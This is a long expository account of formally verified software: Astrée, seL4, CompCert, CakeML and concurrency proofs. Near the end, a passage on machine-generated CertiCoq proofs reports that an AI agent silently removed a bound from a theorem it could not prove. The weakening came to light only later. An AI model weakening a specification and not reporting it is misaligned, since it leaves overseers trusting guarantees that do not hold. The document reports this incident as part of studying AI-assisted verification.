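The B method requires a specification for each system, but some faults, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list, are errors in any program. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), another such error, an arithmetic overflow, led to the destruction of the first Ariane 5 rocket in flight, and the accident renewed interest in formal verification. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, describes a tool that uses abstract interpretation to prove that control programs in C contain no such run-time errors.

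Astrée targets a narrow class of programs. Feret (2013) describes them as running in an endless loop in which they read inputs, compute outputs and wait for the next clock tick. They use no recursion and do not allocate memory while running, but they can exceed 100,000 lines and 10,000 variables, with a great deal of floating-point arithmetic.

Because the loop never ends, the analyser needs ranges that hold after any number of passes. Suppose each pass replaces x with 0.9x + u, where x starts at 0 and the input u lies between −1 and 1. The largest possible x is 1 after one pass, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three, and it keeps growing, so following the passes one by one would never finish. The analyser can instead try a wider range and check that if x starts a pass inside it, x also ends inside it. The range from −10 to 10 works, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Ignoring rounding, which a real analyser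 must also allow for, this proves that x never overflows.

Ranges are too crude for some other filters. One such filter computes each value from the previous two, y₁ and y₂, as 1.5y₁ − 0.7y₂ + u, where the input u is at most 1. If the analyser tracks only that y₁ and y₂ both lie between −M and M, the next value could be as large as 2.2M + 1. This exceeds M however large M is, so the analyser reports a possible overflow. The filter is actually stable, because successive values are never at opposite extremes. Astrée avoids this false alarm with an approximation made for digital filters, which confines the pair of values to an ellipse.

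Engineers must check every alarm, since it may be genuine. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, explained that Airbus had to tune the analysis until no false alarms remained. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the first large success came in November 2003, when the tool analysed 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the A340 in 80 minutes and proved the code free of run-time errors. Cousot (2007) put the equivalent program for the A380 at about a million lines. IEEE CSS reports that Astrée analysed the A380's control code in 14 hours without a false alarm.

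That performance depends on the kind of program as well as the property. *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR, describes run-time errors as a much harder problem in asynchronous software, where tasks do not share one fixed cycle.

### Strength of property and size of code

| | Line 14 safety software | Airbus flight control |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 86,000 lines of Ada | 132,000 lines of C (A340); about 1 million (A380) |
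| Proof | 27,800 obligations | Automatic analysis: 80 minutes (A340); 14 hours (A380) |
| Human effort | 7.1 person-months on interactive proofs, plus modelling | Tuning the analyser to remove false alarms |
| Property | Safety-critical functions meet their specification | No run-time errors |
| Level | Model, translated automatically into source code | Source code |
| Still trusted | Requirements, line data, sensors, prover, translator, compiler, hardware | Input ranges, the analyser, compiler, hardware |

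Astrée covered more than ten times as much code for the A380 as the B proofs did for Line 14, but it proved much less about that code. A program can be free of run-time errors and still move the rudder the wrong way. On Line 14, a comparable mistake would violate the specification if the engineers had specified that behaviour. Airbus therefore did not treat the run-time-error analysis as an alternative to testing, according to Moy and Ledinot. The company replaced tests only where it had proved what individual functions compute.

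Large programs can have stronger proofs, but these take much more work. Huang and colleagues list functional correctness among the properties verified for 350,000 lines of software on the Lockheed C130J transport aircraft. They also list 150,000 lines at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where the work took 250 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take almost 1,700 person-years. Astrée avoids most of this work because its users don't have to write a specification for each function or find an invariant for each loop.

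### Products certified with formal evidence, to 2026

Evidence from formal methods has supported approvals in all three fields. Developers of the Roissy airport shuttle used the B method for software at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level for railways. The aviation authorities accepted Airbus's unit proofs on three aircraft types.

Security products certified at EAL7 include small operating systems. ANSSI (2019), the French cybersecurity agency, certified version 1.0 of ProvenCore, a secure operating-system kernel, at that level in May 2019. In *Formal Proof of a Secure OS Full Trusted Computing Base*, Bolignano (2019) states that the developers proved the kernel down to the code. ProvenRun, the company behind ProvenCore, is seeking only EAL5+, a lower level, for a larger product that combines the kernel with its own hardware and applications.

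Smart cards are the other main example. Nguyen, of the card maker Gemalto, announced an evaluation in which a Java Card product met the EAL7 requirements for development, with proofs in Coq, but did not reach EAL7 for every kind of evidence. *Towards the formal certification of security products*, from the French research institute CEA-List, reports that Thales more recently moved from EAL6 in 2022 to full EAL7 for a card's operating system. CEA-List extended its verification tool to apply general security properties to each line of code automatically, which produced tens of thousands of small proofs.

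Security authorities also certify kernels without formal proof. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0003* (2026), a German certificate valid until April 2031, certifies the L4Re separation kernel at EAL4+. Under the worldwide recognition arrangement, countries generally accept one another's certificates only up to EAL2, so they do not automatically recognise the proofs behind an EAL7 certificate.

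## The seL4 kernel, from 2004

The Computational Logic stack of 1989 included a very simple verified operating-system kernel. The first general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof about its source code was seL4. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, designed it for embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars and aircraft. Their group, Trustworthy Systems, is now at UNSW Sydney. Its list of publications in *The seL4 verification project* begins in 2004. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team finished the main proof on 29 July 2009, when it eliminated the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a theorem not yet proved.

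### Why a microkernel

An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where the hardware cannot protect other software from it, so a single bug can do arbitrary damage. In Linux and most other widely used systems, file systems, network code and device drivers all run in that mode, and the code totals tens of millions of lines. seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the code that must run in privileged mode. It provides threads, address spaces, communication between programs, interrupt handling, and control over which programs may use which resources. Everything else, including the drivers, runs as ordinary programs that the kernel isolates from one another.

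Gernot Heiser, who helped to create the kernel, writes in his 2026 overview *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as large would take about four times the work. Dividing a system into independent modules would reduce the effort, but the functions of a minimal kernel depend so heavily on one another that it can be divided in few places.

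The team also designed seL4 with the proof in mind. The kernel runs with interrupts turned off, so nothing else happens while it changes its own data. A few operations, such as destroying a large object, take too long for that, so they check for a waiting interrupt at chosen points. If there is one, the kernel leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and then starts the operation again.

### From the specification to the C code

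Gerwin Klein and colleagues' 2010 paper on the proof, *seL4*, describes three versions of the kernel, all in the logic of Isabelle/HOL.

The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does, down to the format of its arguments and the errors it reports. It uses simple mathematical objects such as sets and lists, and leaves some choices open, such as which ready thread runs next.

The executable specification defines how the kernel does these things. The programmers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and ran real programs on it in a simulator, while the proof team imported the prototype into Isabelle. In this specification, the scheduler searches queues of threads in order of priority. The queues duplicate information in the threads' own records, so the team had to prove that the two always agree.

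The prototype was too slow for real use, and Haskell needs supporting software much bigger than the kernel. The programmers therefore rewrote the prototype by hand in C. A tool translates the C code into Isabelle, where memory is a function from addresses to bytes. To make this practical, the programmers avoided a few features of C, including pointers to local variables and calls through function pointers.

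The team proved by forward simulation that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The model allows an ordinary program to change any memory it can access in any way, so the theorem covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones. The proof rules out buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and arithmetic errors in the C code it covers. The team also proved that every kernel call terminates.

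Proving the step from the abstract to the executable specification took almost three times as much effort as proving the step from there to C, and 80% of the effort on the first step went into proving invariants.

### An invariant at work: reusing memory

Programs on seL4 act on objects through capabilities, tokens that identify an object and what the holder may do with it. The kernel never allocates memory for itself. After start-up it gives all free memory to an ordinary program, the memory manager, which can call the kernel to turn a free block into a particular kind of object.

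Suppose the manager holds a capability U for a free block and has the kernel turn the block into a thread record. The manager receives a new capability T for the record, and the kernel enters T beneath U in the capability derivation tree. Later the manager wants to use the block for another program's data. If one of the scheduler's queues still pointed to the old record, the kernel would treat that data as a thread record, and a hostile program could choose the record's contents. So before the kernel reuses the block, it must ensure that nothing still refers to it.

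Searching the whole of memory would be far too slow. seL4 only checks, with a quick comparison of pointers, whether U has any descendants in the tree. Three invariants make that check sufficient:

- If a live object, meaning one that other objects may refer to, exists anywhere in memory, the tree contains a capability that covers it.
- That capability is in the right place, so T is beneath U.
- The object and its capability together record enough information to find every object that refers to it.

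When the manager withdraws T, the third invariant lets the kernel find and clear the scheduler's pointer. If U then has no descendants, the other two invariants imply that the block contains no live object, so nothing can refer to it. The check takes very little code, but every operation in the kernel has to preserve all three invariants. A call that copies a capability, for example, must put the copy in the right place in the tree. Klein and colleagues proved about 80 invariants of this kind.

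### Lines of proof and person-years

In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the other 1,200, which run only at start-up. It took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or roughly 27 for every line of C proved. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* estimates that a printout of the proof would have been half a metre thick.

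Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 25 person-years because they cover different work. The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. Another 9 went into languages, tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, bringing the total to 20. Designing, writing, documenting and testing the kernel took about 30 person-months more, and Trustworthy Systems puts the whole effort at about 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues forecast that a team that already had the tools and experience would need 8 person-years for a similar kernel using the same methods, including 6 for the proof.

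Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the C proof brought the total to 160. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. The earlier proof about the design had led to roughly 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them to correct mistakes.

De Millo and his co-authors had warned in 1979 that proofs would no longer hold after a program changed. On seL4, the work a change required depended mainly on how many invariants it disturbed. A new call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. A faster way for programs to reply to one another changed less than 5% of the code, but it violated assumptions about capabilities throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to reprove, 17% of the original effort.

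### Security, machine code and execution time

Functional correctness doesn't guarantee that the specification describes a secure kernel. In 2011 the team published a proof of integrity, the property that a program cannot change data without permission. In 2013 they published a proof of confidentiality, the property that a program cannot learn another program's data without permission. Confidentiality is harder to prove because blocking access to the data isn't enough. If two programs drew on a common pool of kernel memory, one could signal to the other by using up the pool. seL4 has no such pool, and the confidentiality proof covers every channel through data stored in the kernel. It does not cover timing leaks. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes ongoing work at UNSW to prevent these leaks and to verify that the prevention works.

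Integrity and confidentiality both depend on how engineers configure the system. If they give one program write access to another's memory, the integrity theorem does not protect that memory. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, confidentiality holds between groups of programs that the kernel schedules as separate domains, not between every pair of threads.

The compiler may contain a bug or use a different interpretation of C from the one in the proof, so the team built an automatic tool that uses an instruction-set model to compare the compiled kernel with the C code as formalised in Isabelle. With suitable compiler settings, this removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. The tool relies partly on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which offer less assurance than Isabelle. The check had worked only on 32-bit Arm until Heiser announced in *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary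 code* (2021) that it had succeeded on 64-bit RISC-V.

Real-time systems also need an upper limit on how long each kernel operation can take. Researchers established such limits for an older Arm processor, the ARM11, but the analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Heiser reported in March 2026 that his group had re-established the analysis for open-source RISC-V cores. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the programme for a September conference, still listed it among the group's current activities, along with work on reliable limits for individual instructions.

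| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled binary | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ARM11 only, out of date |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for open-source cores |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

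The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the binary check only for 32-bit Arm, but Trustworthy Systems reports it for RISC-V too. On x86, the proof also excludes the "fast path", optimised code for the most common operations.

The newest seL4 proof establishes confidentiality on 64-bit Arm. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, finished it in 2026. This version of the kernel supports virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic, and the registers for both can keep their contents when the processor switches from one program to the next. The proof had to show that the next program cannot learn anything from those contents.

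Each entry applies to particular boards and build options, so somebody who downloads seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel, as Andronick warns. In 2024 the proofs covered 18 of 32 configurations (McInerney, *seL4 verification*, 2024). By March 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* reported verification support for all Arm platforms. The proof files had grown to well over a million lines.

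### What the proofs take on trust

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the remaining assumptions:

- The hand-written assembly code is correct. There are now about 340 lines of it on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel. If it restored the wrong registers, a program could resume with values that belong to another.
- The boot code leaves the kernel in a consistent state. If an invariant is false at the start, the proof gives no reason to think it will ever be true.
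- The kernel manages the caches correctly, including the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. If the kernel took a page of memory away from a program but left the old translation in the TLB, the program could go on writing to the page after it had passed to somebody else.
- The kernel's own addresses behave like ordinary memory. Address translation also applies to the kernel, and the team listed by hand the conditions that keep its view of memory stable, then proved them. If it overlooked a condition, a write to one address might change the data at another.
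- The hardware follows its specification. A design fault, a cosmic ray or a row-hammer attack could invalidate any of the theorems.
- Devices do not misuse direct memory access (DMA), which lets a network card, for instance, write to memory without going through the processor. If the card or its driver gets an address wrong, the card can overwrite the kernel.

On 64-bit Arm and x86, where the binary check is missing, users must also trust the compiler.

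Some of these gaps remain because closing them would complicate every other part of the proof. The thesis *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation* points out that with a faithful model of the TLB, even reading from memory would change the state of the machine. All the major verified kernels of the time therefore assumed without proof that the TLB behaved correctly.

The assumption about DMA is probably the hardest to satisfy on current hardware. *seL4 as a CPU Driver* (2024), a talk at the National University of Singapore, described modern chips as distributed systems of untrustworthy firmware and concluded that seL4's hardware assumptions don't match reality. Many chips include an IOMMU, which restricts the memory each device can reach, but no verified configuration accounts for it. Engineers can instead verify the drivers of devices that use DMA, or leave those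 devices out.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but that small defects have been found in every class of unproved code in the kernel, including the boot code. The Foundation is describing its own product, though it also publishes the faults. In 2026, after an audit of code outside the proofs, it released seL4 17.0.0, which fixed security problems, including several reported by the AI company Anthropic.

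### Time budgets and more than one core

Two versions of seL4 that users have long wanted were still unverified when the main security proofs were finished on 32-bit Arm. One supports mixed-criticality systems (MCS), in which vital and less important tasks share a processor. It gives each task a time budget, so a network driver, for example, can run promptly but for no more than 2 microseconds in every 10.

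MCS adds only about 15% to the code, but it changes many invariants and needs new ones. The kernel stores each task's budget as a list of instalments that become available at different times, and the first instalment must be at least twice the longest time the kernel can take. If it is too small, a loop merges it with the next instalment and checks again. McInerney explains that this loop is certain to end only if the task's whole budget is large enough, so the team had to make that condition an invariant of the system.

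Proofcraft finished proving MCS functionally correct on RISC-V in 2026 and will now adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm. Heiser had written in March that he expected the verification to finish in 2027.

Running seL4 on several processor cores presents a more basic difficulty. On one core, with interrupts off, the proof can treat each kernel call as a single uninterrupted step. With more cores, programs keep running while the kernel works, and a second core may enter the kernel before the first has left. One version of seL4 deals with this by letting only one core into the kernel at a time, but nobody has verified it. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) explains that this version would offer no assurance until a complete concurrent proof was ready.

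Proofcraft is instead verifying a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own share of memory. Programs on different cores communicate through shared memory and interrupts, but the copies of the kernel never access one another's data. This lets the team reuse much of the existing proof and show separately that the copies stay isolated from one another. The team will then prove the whole system correct under full concurrency. The project is scheduled to finish in the third quarter of 2028, according to the seL4 Foundation.

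The multikernel is less flexible because its memory is divided in advance, but it may be faster. According to the summit abstracts, researchers at UNSW found that the lock in the existing multicore version can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. For now, the strongest theorems about seL4 apply to a single core.

### Unproved programs on a proved kernel

seL4 has no file system, network software or device drivers of its own, so most of the software in any system built on it is unproved. The kernel can't correct that software, but it can confine it. An attacker who takes over a program gains the capabilities that the program holds and no others.

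DARPA, the American defence research agency, tried this on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a test flight in February 2017 in which malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer, which ran on seL4. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the helicopter.

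In 2021 DARPA challenged hackers at the DEF CON security conference to take over a drone that also ran on seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. These trials added little to the proof's evidence about the kernel's code, but they tested things the proof leaves out, such as the boot code, the hardware and the engineers' decisions about which program should hold which capability. They revealed less about programs that misuse their legitimate access. If an attacker takes over the software of a position sensor that the flight controller relies on, seL4 will deliver the false readings even though the kernel is working correctly.

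To limit that risk, somebody has to verify the critical programs as well. Heiser's group is attempting this with LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4 and consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines of code each. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. Because the kernel isolates the components from each other, the group can verify each one separately, largely with automatic tools. It expects to finish in 2027.

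## Verified compilers, from 2005

A proof about source code may not hold for the running program if the compiler changes what the code means. For example, before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it checks that the block's capability has no descendants. If a compiler wrongly treated that check as redundant and left it out of the machine code, the running kernel could give a hostile program control of a live thread record, even though every theorem about the kernel's C code would still be true.

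Xavier Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, argued that compiler bugs matter most to people who rely on proofs instead of tests, because testers run the compiled program and can catch the compiler's mistakes too. Some makers of safety-critical software turned off the compiler's optimisations, which made the programs slower, and reviewed the assembly code by hand, which took time.

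The first published proof of a compiler, in 1967, covered only arithmetic expressions. The Computational Logic stack of 1989 included a verified compiler for a small language. CompCert, which Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria began in the mid-2000s, was the first verified compiler for a language widely used in industry. It translates most of C into assembly code, originally for the PowerPC processors common in aircraft.

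### Semantic preservation

CompCert's main theorem states that if the compiler succeeds, and the source program never performs an undefined operation, the compiled program behaves as the source program does. In symbols, for all programs S and C and every behaviour B:

Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B and B ∉ Wrong ⟹ C ⇓ B

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and S ⇓ B means that S runs with behaviour B. A behaviour records the program's inputs and outputs in order, and whether it stops, runs for ever or "goes wrong". Wrong is the set of behaviours in which the program performs an undefined operation, such as reading outside an array. If S has been proved never to go wrong and to meet a specification, C meets the specification too.

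The condition on B allows more optimisation. If a program divides by a number but never uses the result, the compiler can delete the division. When the number is zero, the source program goes wrong but the compiled one doesn't, so a theorem requiring identical behaviour in every case would forbid the deletion.

The faulty binary search does not meet this condition when its sum overflows. CompCert's definition of C, unlike the C standard, makes the sum wrap round, as in Java, but the program then reads outside the array. That read is undefined even in CompCert, so the theorem does not cover that run. Users have to rule out such errors in the source code by other means, for example with the analyser Astrée.

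The theorem has two other limits. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so only use and testing can show that CompCert compiles the programs people need. The behaviours it covers do not include running time, so it would still hold if the compiler turned a constant-time password check into one whose timing reveals the password.

### A simulation proof for 2 + 3

One of CompCert's passes replaces a calculation with its result when the compiler can work out the inputs. Take this program, where a, b and c are registers:

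1. a := 2
2. b := 3
3. c := a + b
4. return c

The pass changes instruction 3 to c := 5. The proof that this preserves the program's meaning uses a relation between the states of the two programs. A state consists of the next instruction's number and the contents of the registers and memory. Two states are related if they are identical and match the values the compiler has inferred: a is 2 before instruction 2, and a is 2 and b is 3 before instruction 3.

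The proof then goes through the instructions:

- Both programs start at instruction 1 with the same registers and memory, so their states are related.
- Instructions 1 and 2 are the same in both programs. They put 2 in a and 3 in b, so the states remain related.
- At instruction 3, the source program adds a and b. The relation guarantees that they contain 2 and 3, so it writes 5 to c. The compiled program writes 5 to c directly, and the states are identical again.
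- At instruction 4 both programs return c, which is 5.

Each step of the compiled program therefore matches one step of the source. The relation must include the facts about a and b, because otherwise a might be 7 at instruction 3 and the replacement would be wrong. If another part of the program could jump to instruction 3 with a different value in a, the compiler could not establish those facts and would have to keep the addition.

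After the replacement, no instruction reads a or b, so a later pass can turn the first two instructions into ones that do nothing. The two programs' registers then differ, so for that pass Leroy's relation requires agreement only on registers whose values the program may still use. Other passes expand one source step into several compiled steps, and the proof matches that one step to the whole sequence.

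The seL4 proof starts from a step of the C code and matches it to a step in the specification. CompCert's proofs go the other way, from the source program to the compiled one, because the source program's execution is easier to follow. This alone shows only that the compiled program can behave as the source does, not that it can't also do something else. Leroy rules out any other behaviour by using deterministic languages, in which a program given the same inputs always does the same thing.

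### Size, speed and use

The 2009 version had 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages. The team could prove the passes separately, because if each one preserves the program's meaning, so does the whole chain. The development took about 3 person-years and came to 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 5,900 of those lines were the compiler's algorithms, 4,200 defined the languages, and the other 32,000 or so were proof. The compiler therefore needed between five and six lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 27 per line of C in seL4. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, since the compiler is written in Rocq's own functional language, which is more compact than C and easier to reason about.

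In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, programs compiled with CompCert ran on average 7% slower than those compiled with the widely used compiler gcc at its basic optimisation level, and 12% slower than at gcc's next level. According to CompCert's current manual, its compiled code runs at about 90% of the speed of gcc's at the basic level on 64-bit ARM.

CompCert's developers announced in March 2026 that the compiler had been qualified for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. They reported that this was the first time a developer of critical avionics software could claim credit under DO-178C and DO-333 for using a particular compiler. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), which reproduces the vendor's announcement, explains that the credit helps show that properties of the source code also hold for the compiled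 code.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof begins after CompCert has turned the text of a C program into a data structure and ends before it has produced a binary. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything outside those limits:

- **Parts of the front end.** The project added a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015. But unproved code still expands the program's macros, splits its text into symbols and adds type information. A mistake in this code once made CompCert choose the wrong one of two variables with the same name, so that an array got 3 bytes instead of 4.
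- **The definition of C.** If CompCert's definition differs from the one a programmer or another proof tool uses, the compiler can be correct and still produce a program that nobody intended.
- **The last steps to assembly code.** The proved part ends with an abstract form of assembly in which one "pseudo-instruction" can copy a block of memory. Unproved code expands these into real instructions and prints the result as text. A version of CompCert for another processor printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result.
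- **Assembling and linking.** Another toolchain, such as gcc's, turns the text into machine code and combines it with other files. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, offers a tool for some processors that compares the binary with CompCert's output.
- **The model of the processor.** In CompCert's model, a pointer is a block of memory and a position within it, but in a real processor it is just a number. The model also doesn't specify what the upper half of a 64-bit register contains when the register holds a 32-bit value. Functions compiled by different compilers have to agree about such details, and nobody has proved that they do.
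- **Memory allocation.** The model assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. In principle, a proved optimisation could delete a program's check for failure, though Monniaux and Boulmé knew of none that does.
- **The tools.** Rocq checks the proof, an unproved translator turns the compiler into the programming language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler produces the program that people run.

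An error in a model can undermine proofs added later. For some processors, CompCert's description of certain pseudo-instructions omitted the fact that they overwrite the register holding a function's return address. The existing compiler never relied on that register at those points, so the omission did no harm. But Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a developer could have added an optimisation that did rely on it, proved the optimisation correct and still obtained machine code that returned to the wrong place.

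Random testing and other checks found faults only in the unproved parts of CompCert. Most were in the final expansion and printing of instructions, and Monniaux and Boulmé thought ordinary systematic testing could have caught them. They found no wrong code caused by Rocq or the translation to OCaml, although academic researchers have worked hard to remove the need to trust that translation.

### CakeML: a compiler that compiles itself inside the logic

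CakeML removes the unproved translation and the OCaml compiler from the trusted computing base. It is a functional language based on Standard ML. Its developers wrote its compiler and proved it correct in HOL4, a descendant of the proof assistant that Cohn used for VIPER. The compiler produces machine code directly, so it needs no external assembler. The project page lists 8 intermediate languages and 6 processor architectures for the latest version.

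A compiler defined in a proof assistant is a mathematical function, and people need a program they can run. The CakeML team obtained one in three steps:

1. A tool translated the compiler function into a CakeML program and proved that the program computes the same results as the function.
2. The team applied the compiler function to that program inside HOL4. The proof kernel checked every step of the calculation, and the result was a theorem stating exactly which machine code the compiler produces from its own source.
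3. The compiler's correctness theorem holds for every CakeML program, including this one. It follows that the machine code behaves like the CakeML program, which in turn behaves like the original function.

CakeML's correctness theorem applies to the compiler's own machine code as installed. With CompCert, a bug in the OCaml compiler could in principle make the installed compiler differ from the one in the proof.

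Users still have to trust HOL4's proof kernel, the definition of the CakeML language and the instruction-set model of their processor. The operating system must load the binary correctly, leave its memory alone and carry out input and output as the model describes. The theorem also allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) reports that for some programs the proofs extend down to the hardware, so users of those programs no longer need to trust the instruction-set model.

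CakeML can't simply replace CompCert. CakeML programs depend on a verified garbage collector, which finds and reuses memory they no longer need, whereas a kernel like seL4 is written in C and manages its own memory.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

Translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman described in 1998, leaves the compiler unproved. After each compilation, a second program called a validator compares the source with the output and accepts the output only if it can establish that the two have the same meaning. Leroy notes that if the validator has been proved correct, the compiler and validator together form a verified compiler, provided they report an error whenever the validator rejects the output.

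CompCert uses this method for register allocation, which decides which variables share a processor register. Two variables can't share one if the program needs both values at the same time. Finding a good allocation takes a complicated search, but checking one mostly means confirming that each conflicting pair has different registers. Leroy's team left the search unproved and verified only the checker. A mistake in the search can make CompCert stop with an error, but can't make it produce a wrong program.

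Validation takes less work than proving the compiler correct when an answer is much easier to check than to find, when the compiler is large and changes often, or when only a few programs matter. The seL4 team had one kernel to compile and wanted to keep using gcc. Its leader, Gernot Heiser, argued against CompCert partly because its proofs use a different logic from Isabelle's, and because nobody could be certain that the two projects defined C the same way. The team's binary check avoids this possible mismatch by starting from the C code as Isabelle represents it.

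Proving a compiler correct takes less work than validating each compilation when many people will compile many programs with it. Users get the guarantee without running a check or investigating its failures. A validator must sometimes reject correct output, because no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs have the same meaning. But a verified compiler's developers may have to repair its proof whenever they change a pass. In 2026, a researcher tried giving most of that kind of work to an AI agent.

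### A compiler pass proved with an AI agent

Earlier systems for writing proofs automatically had proved only some of CompCert's theorems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists one from 2020 that proved 19.4% of 501 theorems and one from 2024 that proved 48.3% of a subset of 118. People had already stated and proved the theorems these systems were given.

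*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a larger task, a new proof for a whole pass of CertiCoq, which compiles Rocq's own programming language to C and WebAssembly. The pass puts programs into administrative normal form (ANF), which names every intermediate result. For example, f(g(x)) becomes "let a = g(x), let b = f(a), return b". Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6.

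The finished proof has 7,783 lines according to the paper's detailed breakdown, though the paper's introduction gives about 6,000. The work took about 96 hours over five days, and the agent was active for roughly 63 of those hours. It ran Rocq or the build system 872 times and received 114 prompts.

People did much of the work that made this possible. Paraskevopoulou and a colleague had spent several months on a 5,294-line proof for a closely related pass, and the agent used it as a template. An earlier attempt, in which the agent tried to finish an abandoned partial proof, had stalled. In the successful attempt, Paraskevopoulou chose the order of the work and reviewed the results. She also pointed out that the agent's first version of the main theorem was too weak to use on a fragment of a larger program, because it did not allow for arbitrary code after the fragment. In one difficult case,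 where a variable could appear twice in a list, she suggested proving that both occurrences have the same value. Near the end she corrected two proof commands by hand.

The difference between several months and five days overstates the saving, because the earlier team had to invent the method that the agent adapted. Paraskevopoulou also kept no record of her own hours, so the human effort is unknown. But she had previously tried to write the ANF proof by hand and put it aside, partly because of its complexity.

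The agent's most worrying mistake was to remove a bound from the theorem, without reporting the change, when it could not prove it. The bound said that the compiled program takes at least as many steps as the source, and the earlier proof had used it to show that programs that run for ever still do so after compilation. ANF can reduce the number of steps. Under CertiCoq's counting rules, a simple function call takes three steps before the pass and two after it. The proof kernel accepted the weaker theorem, and the change was discovered only when the top-level theorem needed the missing part. The agent later produced a counterexample to the original bound but could not find another way to prove that programs that run for ever still do so after compilation. The final theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate, and a program meant to run for ever might stop after compilation.

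## Concurrent systems, cryptographic code and hypervisors, from 2014

The proofs of CompCert and of seL4 on a single core were easier because each program does one thing at a time. In the mid-2010s, several groups took on software without that advantage, such as kernels that run on many cores, databases spread over several machines, and file systems on machines that can lose power halfway through a write. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues list some of these projects among results that many people had thought infeasible five years earlier.

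### Interleavings and ownership

Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each thread reads the counter and then writes back that value plus 1. These four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one thread finishes before the other starts, and the counter ends at 2. In the other four, both threads read 0 before either writes, and the counter ends at 1.

Two threads of m and n steps can interleave in (m + n)! / (m! n!) orders. Two steps each give six orders, which can be checked by hand, but ten each give 184,756 and twenty each give about 138 billion. Three threads of ten steps each give about 5.6 trillion. An older method avoids listing the orders by checking that no step of one thread can falsify any assertion used in the other's proof. This takes roughly 200 checks for two threads of ten steps, but makes each thread's proof depend on the other's code.

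Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed from about 2000, removes most of these checks by recording who owns which part of memory. The assertion x ↦ 3 means that the thread owns location x and that x contains 3. P ∗ Q means that memory splits into two parts with no overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q. Modern authors write {P} C {Q} where Hoare wrote P {C} Q, and in that notation the rule for two threads running side by side is:

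if {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, then {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}

Each thread may access only the data it owns, so threads cannot interfere with each other, and one can prove each correct as if it ran alone. Their steps can still interleave in any order, but the order does not affect the result.

The counter is harder because both threads need it. The usual solution is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time and which owns the counter while nobody holds it:

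1. The lock owns the counter n together with the invariant n = a + b. The numbers a and b exist only in the proof. Thread 1 alone may change a, thread 2 alone may change b, and everything starts at 0.
2. Thread 1 takes the lock and so owns the counter for the moment. It adds 1 to n and 1 to a. The invariant holds again, so the thread may release the lock.
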